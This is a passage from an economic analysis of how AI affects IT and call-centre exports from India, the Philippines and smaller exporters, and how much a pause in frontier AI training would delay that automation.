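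Infosys follows the same pattern. Its AI revenue grew by 29% in the September quarter to 10.5% of the total, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Since total revenue grew by only 1.2%, non-AI revenue must have shrunk by about 1.3%, compared with 1.5% at TCS. At these rates, each company would lose 5–6% of its non-AI revenue in a year.

This doesn't prove that AI destroyed the older business, because companies may only have relabelled some of the work. TCS won an $800 million contract this year from SKF, a Swedish maker of bearings, and calls it an "AI-led business transformation". But the contract also covers running SKF's applications, data, infrastructure and network, which Indian companies were doing for clients long before ChatGPT. If TCS counts the whole contract as AI revenue, new AI work will seem to have replaced some of the older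 work. TCS and Infosys also measure AI revenue differently, as EconoTimes' *TCS and Infosys Report AI Metrics as ‘Anti-AI’ Thesis Lacks Flow Data* (2026) points out.

HCL's numbers are better evidence of new sales, because HCL reports only what it calls advanced AI and also estimates the revenue it loses to AI. Its advanced AI revenue was $219 million in the September quarter, up $96 million, or 78%, from a year earlier. That increase is about 2.6% of HCL's average quarterly revenue in the year to March, which was roughly $3.7 billion. The new work roughly replaces the 2–3% a year that HCL estimates it loses to AI deflation. Advanced AI revenue has grown by 41% in the six months since March, well ahead of the 25–30% a year that HCL's chief executive had hoped for.

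### Budgets, visas, taxes and the rupee

Company heads also blame weak demand. HCL's Vijayakumar said clients were spending less on optional projects and delaying decisions, and his company mentioned tariffs, according to The Week's *Indian IT faces AI reset* (2026). Other companies described disruption from the war in Iran. The brokerage CLSA found no evidence that AI had greatly shrunk large companies' IT services budgets, according to webindia123's *AI volumes may outweigh revenue deflation for IT sector by FY30* (2026).

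Weak demand probably explains part of the companies' slow growth, but it can't be the main reason they lag behind India's exports. American clients that were short of money would also have spent less on their own centres and on other Indian suppliers, so exports would not have grown by 12.8%.

Since September 2025, the US government has charged $100,000 for a new petition for an H-1B, the visa that most Indian engineers use to work in the United States. People born in India received about 70% of H-1B approvals in the 2025 fiscal year. IANS's *What Democratic Congress means for H-1B, Indian professionals* (2026) explains that Congress can't easily remove the fee because President Trump could veto the bill. If the five engineers who flew to Ohio all needed new visas, the supplier would pay $500,000, more than half of its yearly profit on the ninety engineers in Bengaluru.

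The fee hurts companies more than it hurts India. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, warned that it could force American companies to move work abroad, according to IANS's *H-1B fee may drive American jobs abroad* (2026). If a supplier replaces an engineer in Ohio, billed at $120,000, with one in Bengaluru, billed at $50,000, its revenue falls by $70,000. But India's exports rise by $50,000 in the central bank's figures, which cover only work done off-site. This could explain some of the gap between the companies' results and the export total, even if AI and GCCs had no effect. The fee's effect was probably small in the year to March 2026, since it began halfway through the year and applied only to new petitions.

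In October 2026 the US government also stopped eight technology companies, including Indian ones, from sponsoring workers for green cards. The Global Trade Research Initiative, an Indian think tank, warned that restrictions on outsourcing could follow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *GTRI* (2026). The freeze came too late to affect the results to September.

A proposed US tax on outsourcing has not become law. Senator Bernie Moreno's *HIRE Act* (US Senate, 2025) would put a 25% tax on American payments to foreigners for services that benefit American consumers. On the Ohio contract, the tax would be $1.1 million on the $4.5 million paid for engineers in Bengaluru, and the insurer would still save $5.2 million a year. By April 2026 the bill had no co-sponsors and had received no hearings, according to *Is the HIRE Act Stalled?* (Nagpal, 2026). The bill might still have made some clients hesitate.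 *Not the Tax, but the Turmoil* (Outlook Business) quotes experts who thought the uncertainty would do more harm than the tax.

The ten companies' revenue grew by 8.1% in rupees but only 3.6% in dollars, because the rupee fell against the dollar. At the same exchange rates, TCS's 4.6% growth in rupees becomes almost nothing in dollars. But the weaker rupee can't explain the gap between the companies' growth and export growth, because Business Standard compares both in dollars.

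### Lasting loss or temporary dip

Analysts and company heads mostly agree that AI is lowering prices. They disagree about whether new work will make up for it.

Kotak Institutional Equities, a brokerage, expects more pressure on the established companies. Some global financial firms have reported productivity gains of 20–40% in software development, and Kotak thinks AI agents could raise them further, according to webindia123's *Agentic AI adoption by global banks could put further pressure* (2026). Venu Lambu, chief executive of LTM, another large Indian supplier, said that companies were competing for traditional large deals at prices that had become "a bit unmanageable". In one deal, HCL agreed to run cloud systems for E.ON, a German energy company, for free in the first year, according to two people who spoke to Reuters.

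However, Tech Mahindra's managers deny that AI is reducing revenue, and Infosys admits that AI is replacing some of its older services but says new ones make up for it. CLSA expects a loss at first, then growth, with new work outweighing price cuts by about 2030. Systematix, another brokerage, also expects new demand to win in the long run, because cheaper AI will make more projects worth doing. It cites Cognizant, which used AI to rebuild a logistics company's software for 37% less than the usual cost. At that discount, clients would have to order 59% more projects to keep suppliers' revenue the same. Companies with many postponed software projects might do that, but probably not within a year or two.

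Brokers also disagree about whether the pressure is easing. Systematix found it broadly stable in the September quarter, while Kotak Neo, a trading platform from the same group as Kotak Institutional Equities, thinks it is moderating, according to EconoTimes' *TCS Reports $3.1 Billion Annualized AI Revenue, More Than 10% of Sales* (2026). Systematix warns that it could intensify as models improve, and clients can ask for a further discount at each renewal while that continues. If models stopped improving, clients could still demand one discount for today's tools but would then have less reason to ask for another.

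### How much of the loss is due to AI

The most useful estimate is still HCL's 2–3% of revenue a year. The brokerage ICICI Direct gives the same range for traditional IT services, and Ellison cites a Motilal Oswal estimate that AI could eliminate 9–12% of the industry's revenue over four years, or about 2–3% a year. The brokers may partly be repeating what companies tell them, so their agreement is weak confirmation. But the range also fits the discounts that Persistent's clients want. If clients get 25–30% off two fifths of all work, and contracts last four years, average prices fall by 2.5–3% a year.

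For the ten listed companies, a 2–3% loss of revenue to AI deflation is $1.8–2.7 billion a year, before counting new AI work. Without that loss, their revenue might have grown by about 6% instead of 3.6%, still less than half as fast as India's exports. AI deflation therefore explains at most a third of the gap between the two growth rates. GCCs and other suppliers probably explain most of the rest.

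Applying the same 2–3% to all of India's software exports gives $3.6–5.4 billion. This is probably too high, because a GCC doesn't have to offer its parent company a discount to keep the work. New AI projects also replaced some of the loss. A reasonable estimate is that AI cost India between nothing and $5 billion in exports in the year to March 2026, probably towards the lower end, while total exports grew by $23 billion.

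The loss may have grown since then. Clients can now buy much better models than they could in March, and older business at TCS and Infosys is shrinking faster than 2–3% a year, although relabelled contracts and weak demand explain some of that decline. Whatever the cause, the two companies' total revenue was still rising in September. The clearest damage so far is to mid-career software testers and maintenance engineers, who can lose their jobs even while India's exports grow.

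## What AI has done to outsourcing in the Philippines and smaller exporters

The Philippine outsourcing industry mostly sells customer support. Its contact centres, which handle calls, chats and emails for foreign companies, employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 89% of the IT and business process management (IT-BPM) workforce. They earned $33.9 billion of the sector's $40 billion, according to industry figures in the Daily Tribune's *AI remains helpful to contact centers*. In India, outsourced business processes of every kind bring in less than a fifth of the industry's revenue.

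Many of the 1.68 million workers probably never answer a call. *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?*, a World Bank study by Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025), puts the 2024 workforce at 1.6 million in contact centres, 250,000 in back offices, 190,000 in health care services such as medical billing, and 180,000 in IT services and software. These figures add up to 2.2 million, but the whole sector had 1.82 million workers, so the categories must overlap by about 400,000. If the overlap is all in the contact-centre figure, about 1.2 million people do customer support.

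Only about a tenth of the workforce builds or runs software. This is a disadvantage because, as Bjurman Bergman and Wang point out, software companies can develop and sell AI products, while call centres may have to compete with them. Cheaper support also probably creates less new demand than cheaper software.

### Growth in 2025 and lower targets for 2028

The sector added about 80,000 jobs and $2 billion of revenue in 2025. Contact centres added 60,000 of those jobs and, by their own association's figures, $2.2 billion of revenue. That exceeds the sector's total, probably because of rounding, and leaves little revenue growth for the rest of the sector. Contact-centre work, which AI seemed most likely to take, was still expanding. *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, November 2026) reported that employment was still rising.

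But revenue growth fell from 9.2% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and employment growth fell from 8.2% to 4.4%, according to Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox*. In July 2026 the industry's main association, IBPAP, cut the 2028 targets it had set in 2022. The table takes the old and new targets from *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (Cruz, 2026), and its last column divides revenue by workers.

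| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 billion | 1.90 million | $21,100 |
| 2026 forecast | $42.3 billion | 1.96 million | $21,600 |
| 2027 forecast | $45.3 billion | 1.99 million | $22,800 |
| 2028, low case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |
| 2028, high case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |

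In the low case, the sector would employ 50,000 fewer people in 2028 than in 2025 but earn $3.3 billion more. Even in the high case, revenue and jobs would both be about 14% below their original targets.

The original target was already out of reach. To get from $40 billion to $59 billion in three years, revenue would have had to grow by almost 14% a year, nearly three times as fast as in 2025. Part of the July cut therefore reflects that the sector had fallen behind. The high case for jobs needs growth of about 4% a year, slightly less than the sector managed in 2025, so IBPAP's best case is roughly that hiring doesn't slow any further.

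IBPAP's outgoing president, Jack Madrid, said its strategy had shifted from adding staff to developing skills for AI and higher-value services, according to Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026). But the new plan's high case implies revenue of $23,600 per worker, the same as the original target set in 2022, before ChatGPT. IBPAP also now expects a smaller industry than it did in the 2022 plan.

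### Why IBPAP lowered its targets

Madrid blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and stronger competition from abroad. He named South Africa, Egypt, Poland, Vietnam, Colombia and Costa Rica as rivals, and said clients were taking longer to decide where to expand. The low case also allows for shortages of skilled workers, poor infrastructure, the difficulty of doing business in the Philippines and government policies that might put off investors, so it is not an estimate of AI's effect alone. A frontier pause would leave most of those problems in place.

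Madrid also played down the damage so far. He said AI had "not really" reached a large scale, and IBPAP's members had found other work for the entry-level staff it affected, according to Zapanta in *Philippine BPOs slash growth goals on AI shift*. An industry association has reasons to reassure clients and recruits, but IBPAP cut its own targets at the same briefing, which makes these claims more believable than ordinary promotion.

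Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, goes further and argues that AI is helping the industry grow. In a post described in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026), he wrote that as calls become cheaper, companies serve more customers and buy more calls. His evidence is that Philippine call-centre employment nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to about 2 million (apparently the figure for the whole sector), and that unemployment fell from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026.

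Neither number is strong evidence for the argument. Much of the job growth came before companies had generative AI, and growth has been slower since 2023. If cheaper calls were creating a boom, growth should have sped up. Unemployment was high in 2021 because of the pandemic. The outsourcing sector also has less than 4% of the country's jobs, so losing 100,000 of them would raise the unemployment rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

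Revenue per worker is also a poor test of whether AI is replacing people. It rose by only about 0.6% in 2025, but that doesn't show that AI changed little. If an AI tool lets a Manila agent handle 15% more calls an hour and the phone company still pays $11 an hour, revenue per worker doesn't change. The lost work appears instead as slower growth in both revenue and jobs, which is what the Philippines has had.

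That slowdown gives a rough upper limit on the damage from AI. If revenue had grown by 9.2% in 2025, as it did in 2023, the sector would have earned about $1.6 billion more. Clients' hesitation and foreign competition must explain some of the shortfall, and 2023 may have been an unusually good year. AI therefore probably cost the Philippines well under $1.6 billion in 2025, or less than 4% of the sector's revenue.

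### How exposed Philippine jobs are

The most detailed study of exposure is an International Monetary Fund working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, by Cucio and Hennig (2025). It gives each occupation two scores. The exposure score is based on ten uses of AI, including translation, speech recognition and video games. It combines survey ratings of how relevant each use is to various human abilities with US government data on how much each occupation relies on those abilities. The complementarity score estimates how well a job's other features, such as responsibility for serious decisions, protect the worker from replacement.

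Cucio and Hennig call a score high if it is above the median for all occupations. They matched the scores to a Philippine labour survey from October 2022, which covered about 80,000 employed people, and found that 36% of workers had highly exposed jobs. For 22% of all workers, complementarity was also high, so AI would be more likely to help than replace them. The other 14% were in jobs at risk of displacement.

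Within services, outsourcing had the highest proportion of jobs at risk. In the survey category that includes call centres, 73% of workers were contact-centre clerks. But outsourcing employs only about 3% of the national workforce, so most of the 14% of workers at risk must work elsewhere, for example as secretaries or government clerks. Many of them don't export anything, so the 14% figure is a poor measure of how much foreign income is at risk.

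Using the median as the cutoff also means that half of all occupations count as highly exposed, however capable AI is. If AI became much better at every task, the ranking of jobs could stay the same, and so could the 36%. The scores are a useful guide to which jobs AI might affect first, but they don't measure how many jobs today's models could do or how many more a better model could do.

Jobs exposed to automation are not always lost. Cucio and Hennig cite a 2017 estimate by the International Labour Organization that 89% of Philippine outsourcing workers were at high risk of automation, but the sector has since added hundreds of thousands of jobs. The 2017 study was mainly about cloud computing and software that follows fixed rules, neither of which can hold a conversation with an angry customer. Its failure as a forecast is therefore only weak evidence that newer AI will spare these jobs.

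### What companies and job adverts show

World Bank economists Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed people at 40 exporting companies in the Philippines and Uzbekistan about how companies were using AI, along with 20 workers and 15 officials and other experts. Contact centres were using it to train and coach agents and to write up calls. Automatic summaries alone saved 30–60 seconds a call, or about 10% of the agent's time. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, passing that saving on to clients as lower prices would reduce a supplier's revenue by about 5%.

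Some companies expected AI to take over up to half of simple tasks and calls, such as password resets, within three years. Human agents would then spend more of their time on complaints and payments. Only about 15% of applicants get jobs in the sector now, and that share could fall if the work becomes harder. The biggest obstacles to faster automation were clients' old computer systems, poor data and reluctance to pay for AI before they knew it would work.

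IBPAP's survey, which the World Bank study reproduces, found that 8% of companies had lost jobs because of AI and 13% had gained them. These are percentages of companies, not jobs, so they don't show whether AI created more jobs than it destroyed. Concentrix, which employs 100,000 people in the Philippines, could cut more jobs than dozens of small companies add.

By 2024, job adverts for contact-centre clerks and IT staff in the Philippines had fallen to less than half their level in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Adverts for shop assistants rose over the same period, so a weak economy can't be the whole explanation.

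AI probably isn't the whole explanation either, because employment in the sector kept growing while adverts fell. Call centres advertise mostly to replace people who leave. If a centre with 1,000 agents loses 40% of them a year and wants to grow by 5%, it has to hire 450 people. If it loses only 20%, it has to hire 250 to grow just as fast. Companies told the World Bank that AI training had made new agents less likely to quit, and workers may also stay when they see fewer openings. A drop from 450 vacancies to 250 would still make it much harder for young people to find a first job.

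### Workers on "floating status"

Unions say the industry's figures leave out many of the job losses. Under Philippine law, an employer can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months when it has no work for them. They get no pay but are still employees on paper, so a count of employees could include them. Workers on floating status at Wipro could not look for similar work elsewhere, according to Rappler's *After back-to-back disasters, 400 Cebu BPO workers face job uncertainty* (2025).

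Wipro put about 400 people in Cebu on floating status in November 2025, weeks after an earthquake and a typhoon. Nearshore Americas reports that the stated reason was poor performance. The BPO Industry Employees' Network (BIEN), a union, estimates that job cuts affected at least 1,500 people at TTEC, an American company with about 23,000 employees in the Philippines. The Daily Guardian's *‘MASS JOB CUTS’* reports that some workers said managers had pressed them to resign, and others said they had been left on floating status with no date for new work.

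However, AI doesn't seem to have caused the TTEC cuts. CTUHR, a labour rights group, says in *BPO company’s layoffs, rights violations should be probed* (2026) that the cuts followed a dispute with Verizon, the American phone company, which had found that TTEC was manipulating customer surveys to earn bonuses. Castor reports in *TTEC calls Philippine layoffs ‘need-based’ as workers push back* that TTEC said only that it adjusts staffing to clients' needs and follows the law. More than 60 workers in Iloilo have filed a complaint for illegal dismissal.

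BIEN gives a clearer example of AI replacing workers. Call centres used to employ people to listen to recorded calls and grade the agents, but software now does this. Hundreds of these workers were moved to other jobs, put on floating status or dismissed, according to Davao Today's *AI agents to wipe out call center industry*. The same article says that agents now get 170 seconds to finish a task, down from 200. This 15% cut is close to the time saving economists measured when they gave support staff an AI assistant.

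The Wipro and TTEC cases together involve about 1,900 people, or 0.1% of the sector's workforce. Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs, so some similar cases have surely gone unreported, but it would take dozens of them for floating status to turn the growth of 2025 into a decline.

### What the statistics miss

*AI and the entry-level squeeze in BPO* (The Manila Times, 2026) describes a worker it calls Jose, who spent more than ten years at a large outsourcing company. His department wrote reports on agents' performance. The company automated the reports, stopped hiring from outside and eventually cut half the department. It recorded the job cuts as redundancies, and Jose doubts that any company would write "due to AI" on the form it sends to the labour department.

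Companies can also exaggerate AI's role. In People Matters' *Generative AI puts Philippines BPO jobs under pressure*, Paul Quintos, a professor at the University of the Philippines, warns that some may blame AI for cuts caused by weak demand. Blaming AI may impress foreign investors, while a redundancy notice that doesn't mention AI avoids awkward questions from Philippine officials. The same company might have reasons to do both, so neither announcements nor official filings are a reliable count of jobs lost to AI.

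The Manila Times also points out that nobody has published Philippine outsourcing employment by age. In the United States, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% from its 2022 peak, while older developers have gained jobs. If the same were happening in the Philippines, total outsourcing employment could keep rising for years while graduates found it harder to get hired. About 850,000 people graduate in the country each year, and contact centres have been one of the main places where they start work.

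Freelancers are missing too, because the industry's headcount covers only full-time employees. Ethel de Borja, a freelance writer, lost her paid work when clients switched to AI. No company dismissed her, so there was no redundancy to report. Cucio and Hennig cite a study that found freelancers in writing-related work got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less after generative AI became public. That study dates from 2023, when the tools were far weaker.

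### American limits on foreign call centres

Nearly three quarters of Philippine contact centres' clients are in the United States, where some politicians want to bring the work home. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), from Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice, would create a public list of employers that move call-centre work overseas and bar them from federal grants and guaranteed loans. Companies would have to tell callers where the agent is and, Gallego said, whether they are talking to an AI (Senator Jim Justice, 2025). The Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by June 2026 (Congress Docket, 2025).

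The US telecoms regulator, the FCC, may act sooner. In March 2026 it asked for comments on possible rules, including tests of American English for foreign agents. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, wrote that "It is time for this offshoring to end" (Carr 2026, *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*). One rule would cap the share of customer calls that a company can send abroad. The proposal uses 30% as an example, according to the law firm Cooley's *FCC Proposes Sweeping Rules on Foreign Call Centers* (2026).

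Under a 30% cap, the call centre in Manila that works for an American phone company would sell 300,000 hours a year instead of a million. The phone company would pay Americans $30 an hour for the other 700,000, which would raise its bill from $11 million to $24.3 million. It would then have a much stronger reason to buy AI, because replacing an hour of American labour would save $30, compared with $11 for an hour in Manila. Americans might take some of the calls for a while, but few of those calls would ever return to Manila.

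The national effect would be smaller because the FCC has limited authority outside communications companies. According to IBPAP figures in the IMF paper, technology, media and telecoms clients account for 14–18% of the Philippine industry. North America buys about 70% of the industry's services. These shares imply at most about $5 billion of revenue from North American clients in those sectors, some of it from technology companies the FCC may not be able to regulate. If every affected client now sends all its calls abroad, a 30% cap would cost the industry up to $3.5 billion, almost two years of growth at the 2025 rate.

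The outsourcing tax in Senator Moreno's HIRE Act would affect more industries but do less harm to each contract. A 25% tax would add $2.75 million to the phone company's $11 million bill, and the work would still cost less than half as much in Manila as in the United States.

None of these measures was in force in 2025, so they can't have directly caused that year's slowdown. They may be one reason clients now hesitate to expand, and the outsourcing industries of both countries were preparing to fight them by June, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026). Over the next few years, a cap on foreign calls could easily matter more to the Manila call centre than whether AI companies train a better model.

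### Smaller exporters

Uzbekistan, the other country in the World Bank study, is at a much earlier stage. The companies Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed there employed just over 2,300 people in contact centres, software and logistics services. Like their Philippine counterparts, most saw AI as helpful and doubted that it would replace them. This is weak evidence about jobs, because small companies that are still growing can automate a lot of work without dismissing anyone.

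Uzbekistan has few existing jobs for a pause to protect, and it could lose more from jobs that never appear. The Philippines built a workforce of 1.9 million when handling more calls took more of agents' time, but a country that starts now may need far fewer people for the same contracts. A pause might give Uzbekistan a few more years to hire under the old conditions. But according to the World Bank study, late starters can build their companies around AI from the beginning, and better models would make that more worthwhile.

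Vietnam has many skilled programmers but modest exports of digital services. The services it could sell are more like India's than the Philippines', and it might gain if cheaper software leads clients to order more. Pakistan has many freelancers who sell directly to foreign clients. According to the World Bank study, freelance work is especially easy to replace because a client often buys a single task, such as a translation, which AI can do from start to finish. But freelancers who can use AI may move up to better work. On Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, AI was associated with an 11.5% rise in average earnings per contract.

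South Africa, Egypt, Colombia and Costa Rica compete with the Philippines for service centres, and AI could move work between these exporters. Filipino agents have long had an advantage in the American market because their accents are easy for Americans to understand. Software can now change an agent's accent during a call. Bjurman Bergman and Wang think this could help Philippine call centres recruit outside Manila, but could also let lower-wage countries take contracts from them.

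Suppose a call centre in one of those countries charges $9 an hour, and accent software makes its agents as good as those in Manila, where the rate is $11. The phone company would save $2 million a year by moving all its calls. If better AI later handled 90% of the work, moving the rest would save only $200,000, which might not cover the cost of changing suppliers. A pause that delayed the better AI but left companies with accent software would therefore keep more of this work for people, though some of it would move from the Philippines to countries with lower rates.

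## How much automation a frontier pause would delay

A halt in training would protect only work whose automation requires a better model than clients can buy now. Its value to exporters depends on how much of that work there is and how long the halt would actually delay the better model.

### Which work needs better models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can do, a method introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks and give the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. By November 2026 public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI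 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

That pace is roughly tenfold a year. If a halt began today and the trend would otherwise have continued, clients next December would still have models with 27-hour time horizons instead of 270-hour ones (almost seven working weeks). The pace is better established than the hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human timings could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. For the latest models, the horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

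Much of the maintenance on an insurer's claims software consists of tasks short enough for existing AI models. Fixing a bug or adding a field to a form often takes an engineer a few hours, and automated tests can show whether the change works. A model that succeeds half the time is useful there, because the insurer can run it again when the tests fail. If the attempts were independent, at least one of four would succeed 94% of the time. They aren't fully independent, since a model that misreads an old program once will often misread it again. A pause would therefore do little to protect maintenance engineers in Bengaluru from automation.

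Replacing the whole claims system is a much larger job. At $50,000 a year per engineer, a $10 million project pays for 200 years of work. AI agents could take over most of this without being able to work alone for 200 years, because they can split the project into thousands of small tasks, as engineers do. But someone still has to decide what the new system should do and find out which oddities of the old one the insurer's staff rely on. Models that can work alone for weeks would take over more of these duties than today's models can. A pause would probably preserve the most work in whole projects, though cheaper software could also bring in the most new orders there.

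Complex complaints are hard for AI because they call for judgment. In a dispute over a phone bill, for example, an agent has to weigh the customer's story against the company's rules, and no automatic test can show whether the decision was right. METR also tested models on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

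The research group Epoch AI found a similar divide in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, where the measures that had sped up were mostly about programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, so it is easy to train a model by rewarding correct ones. If AI is improving slowly at handling complaints, a one-year halt would save few of those jobs. Per dollar of exports, a halt should therefore be worth more to India, which sells mostly software work, than to the Philippines.

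AI customers' behaviour fits this pattern. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. In programming, a leading model typically lost half its share of usage in nine weeks as newer models appeared. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation its share didn't fall at all. Programmers evidently want each improvement, while people who buy translation seem satisfied with what they have. If so, a pause would do almost nothing for a freelance translator in Pakistan. But OpenRouter's customers switch more readily than a large insurer, so nine weeks is a poor guide to how fast the Ohio insurer would move.

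| Exported work | What today's models can do | What a training halt would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted calls | Complete many of the simple ones | Little |
| Complex complaints | Help agents, but settle few cases alone | Much of the work, but little of it was at immediate risk |
| Code maintenance | Do many short jobs that tests can check | Little |
| Whole software projects | Do many of the parts, but need people to plan and combine them | The most |

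Clients are also far from making full use of today's models. Only a fifth of the customer service leaders in Gartner's survey had cut human agents because of AI. At Philippine call centres, clients' old computer systems and poor data were slowing automation. Better models might cope with bad data, but clients could also clean up their data during a pause and automate more work with the models they already have.

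Today's models are still some way from replacing whole workers. In November, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to the summary in its *Our latest work*. The six included the two that lead its overall ranking.

This evidence suggests that today's models could cause between a third and two thirds of the eventual loss. The range is a rough judgement, since nobody has measured the share. The share rises with each new release, so a pause starting in 2028 would protect less than one starting now.

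### What would keep changing during a halt

During a pause, clients would keep adopting AI and software companies would keep building better products on existing models. If a phone company's voice agent fails because it can't open a customer's account, for example, the company's own programmers can fix the problem by building a better connection to its database.

A pause might even speed up automation with existing models. Businesses now have a reason to wait, because a company that spends six months fitting a model into its claims system may find a much better one on sale before it finishes. A pause would remove that reason, and it would free engineers at AI companies to help clients.

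AI would probably keep getting cheaper too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost falls 75-fold a year when an ability is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Phone companies automating simple calls with two-year-old abilities should therefore expect something closer to the slower rate.

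Most of this fall in price seems to need new models. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of AI of a given quality on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year. The posted prices of existing models didn't fall, and customers saved money by moving to newer ones. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year and attributed about 3-fold to better algorithms, a category that can include better training data and copying a large model's abilities into a small one. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.7 to 3.3 for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which could continue without any training.

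But a new model can be cheaper without being more capable. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matches an early o3 model's score on a hard science exam at less than a seven-hundredth of the cost per question. If a pause stopped only the training of more capable models, OpenAI could still build cheap models like Luna. A ban on all large training runs might prevent that, and prices would then fall more slowly.

The price of using existing AI models would keep falling during a pause, because companies can learn to run an old model more efficiently. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% and credited improvements in the systems that run it rather than any change to the model, according to *The Real AI Cost War*.

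Cheaper AI would make little difference to call centres. In the Manila example, the phone company pays an average of $1.22 a call if it tries the best voice system first and sends the calls that system can't complete to agents in Manila. If AI cost a thirteenth as much, the average would fall only to $1.02, because almost all of the remaining cost is for people. If the AI stayed at its current price but completed 90% of calls, the average would fall to 39 cents. A pause that held back better voice systems would protect many of the remaining agents even as AI prices fell.

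Cheaper AI matters more in software, because a coding tool can attempt the same task many times. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, when a model can already do a task by working for longer, paying for the extra work often seems more efficient than training the model further. Further training also lets a model do tasks that the old one could not do however long it ran, and those are the tasks a pause would protect from automation.

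A halt would free chips for running models. An AI company that used half its chips for training could serve twice as many customers by moving those chips to running models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so a doubling equals only about five months of growth at that rate. A long halt might eventually leave fewer chips for running models, if investors lost interest in buying chips for old models.

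Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would also spread during a pause. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best ones that fit on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. If that is still true, and a pause lets smaller developers catch up with the leaders, the phone company could run a model close to today's best on its own computers within a year. It would no longer depend on an American AI company's prices or rules.

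### How long the delay would last

The effective delay, meaning how long a pause postpones the automation of exported work, may be much shorter than the pause itself, partly because companies that don't pause keep developing AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), says the leading American developers are usually a few months apart or less, and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than 6–12 months.

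Suppose American companies stop for three years and Chinese companies don't. After 6–12 months the Chinese models draw level, and from then on they improve as the American ones would have done, only 6–12 months later. The insurer in Ohio has to wait that long for each improvement, but no longer. However long an American halt lasts, its effective delay can't exceed the American lead, unless the US government also keeps companies from using Chinese models. (Chinese developers might slow down if they had no new American models to learn from, which would lengthen the delay somewhat.)

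AI companies would shorten the delay further by catching up after the pause. If the pause covered only training, researchers could still find better algorithms, collect data and run small experiments, and companies could still install chips. The first model released afterwards would then be much better than the one it replaced, and clients would get most of the missed progress at once. Exporters would have more time before they lost work to automation, but they would then lose it faster.

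A waiting period on AI research can delay progress by more than its own length. Amodei proposes that AI companies wait 60–90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested a 60-day wait in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, because each generation of models had to wait and the delays added up. Gould and Bostock consider even that delay too short, since researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

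These delays depend on how fast AI is improving. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research is probably the main reason. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a month's pause would hold back much more progress than it would have a year ago. But AI would also help companies catch up faster after the pause, especially if they let it keep doing research while training stopped.

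### What a delay would save

Let *L* be the export revenue that automation would eventually cost the exporting countries each year, *g* the share of that loss that existing models can cause, and *d* the effective delay in years. The halt doesn't affect the part due to existing models, so only (1 − *g*) × *L* arrives later. Then, before discounting:

**total saved ≈ (1 − *g*) × *L* × *d***

As an illustration, suppose *L* is $60 billion a year. If existing models can cause two thirds of that loss, a one-year delay saves $20 billion. If they can cause only a third, it saves $40 billion. Either amount is a one-time total.

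The gain from a pause would also arrive gradually. Suppose the annual loss from better models would rise in equal steps over five years to $20 billion. The table shows only this loss, in billions of dollars a year. It excludes the loss from existing models, which would eventually reach another $40 billion a year with or without the pause.

| Year | Loss without a pause | Loss with a one-year delay | Saved |
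|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
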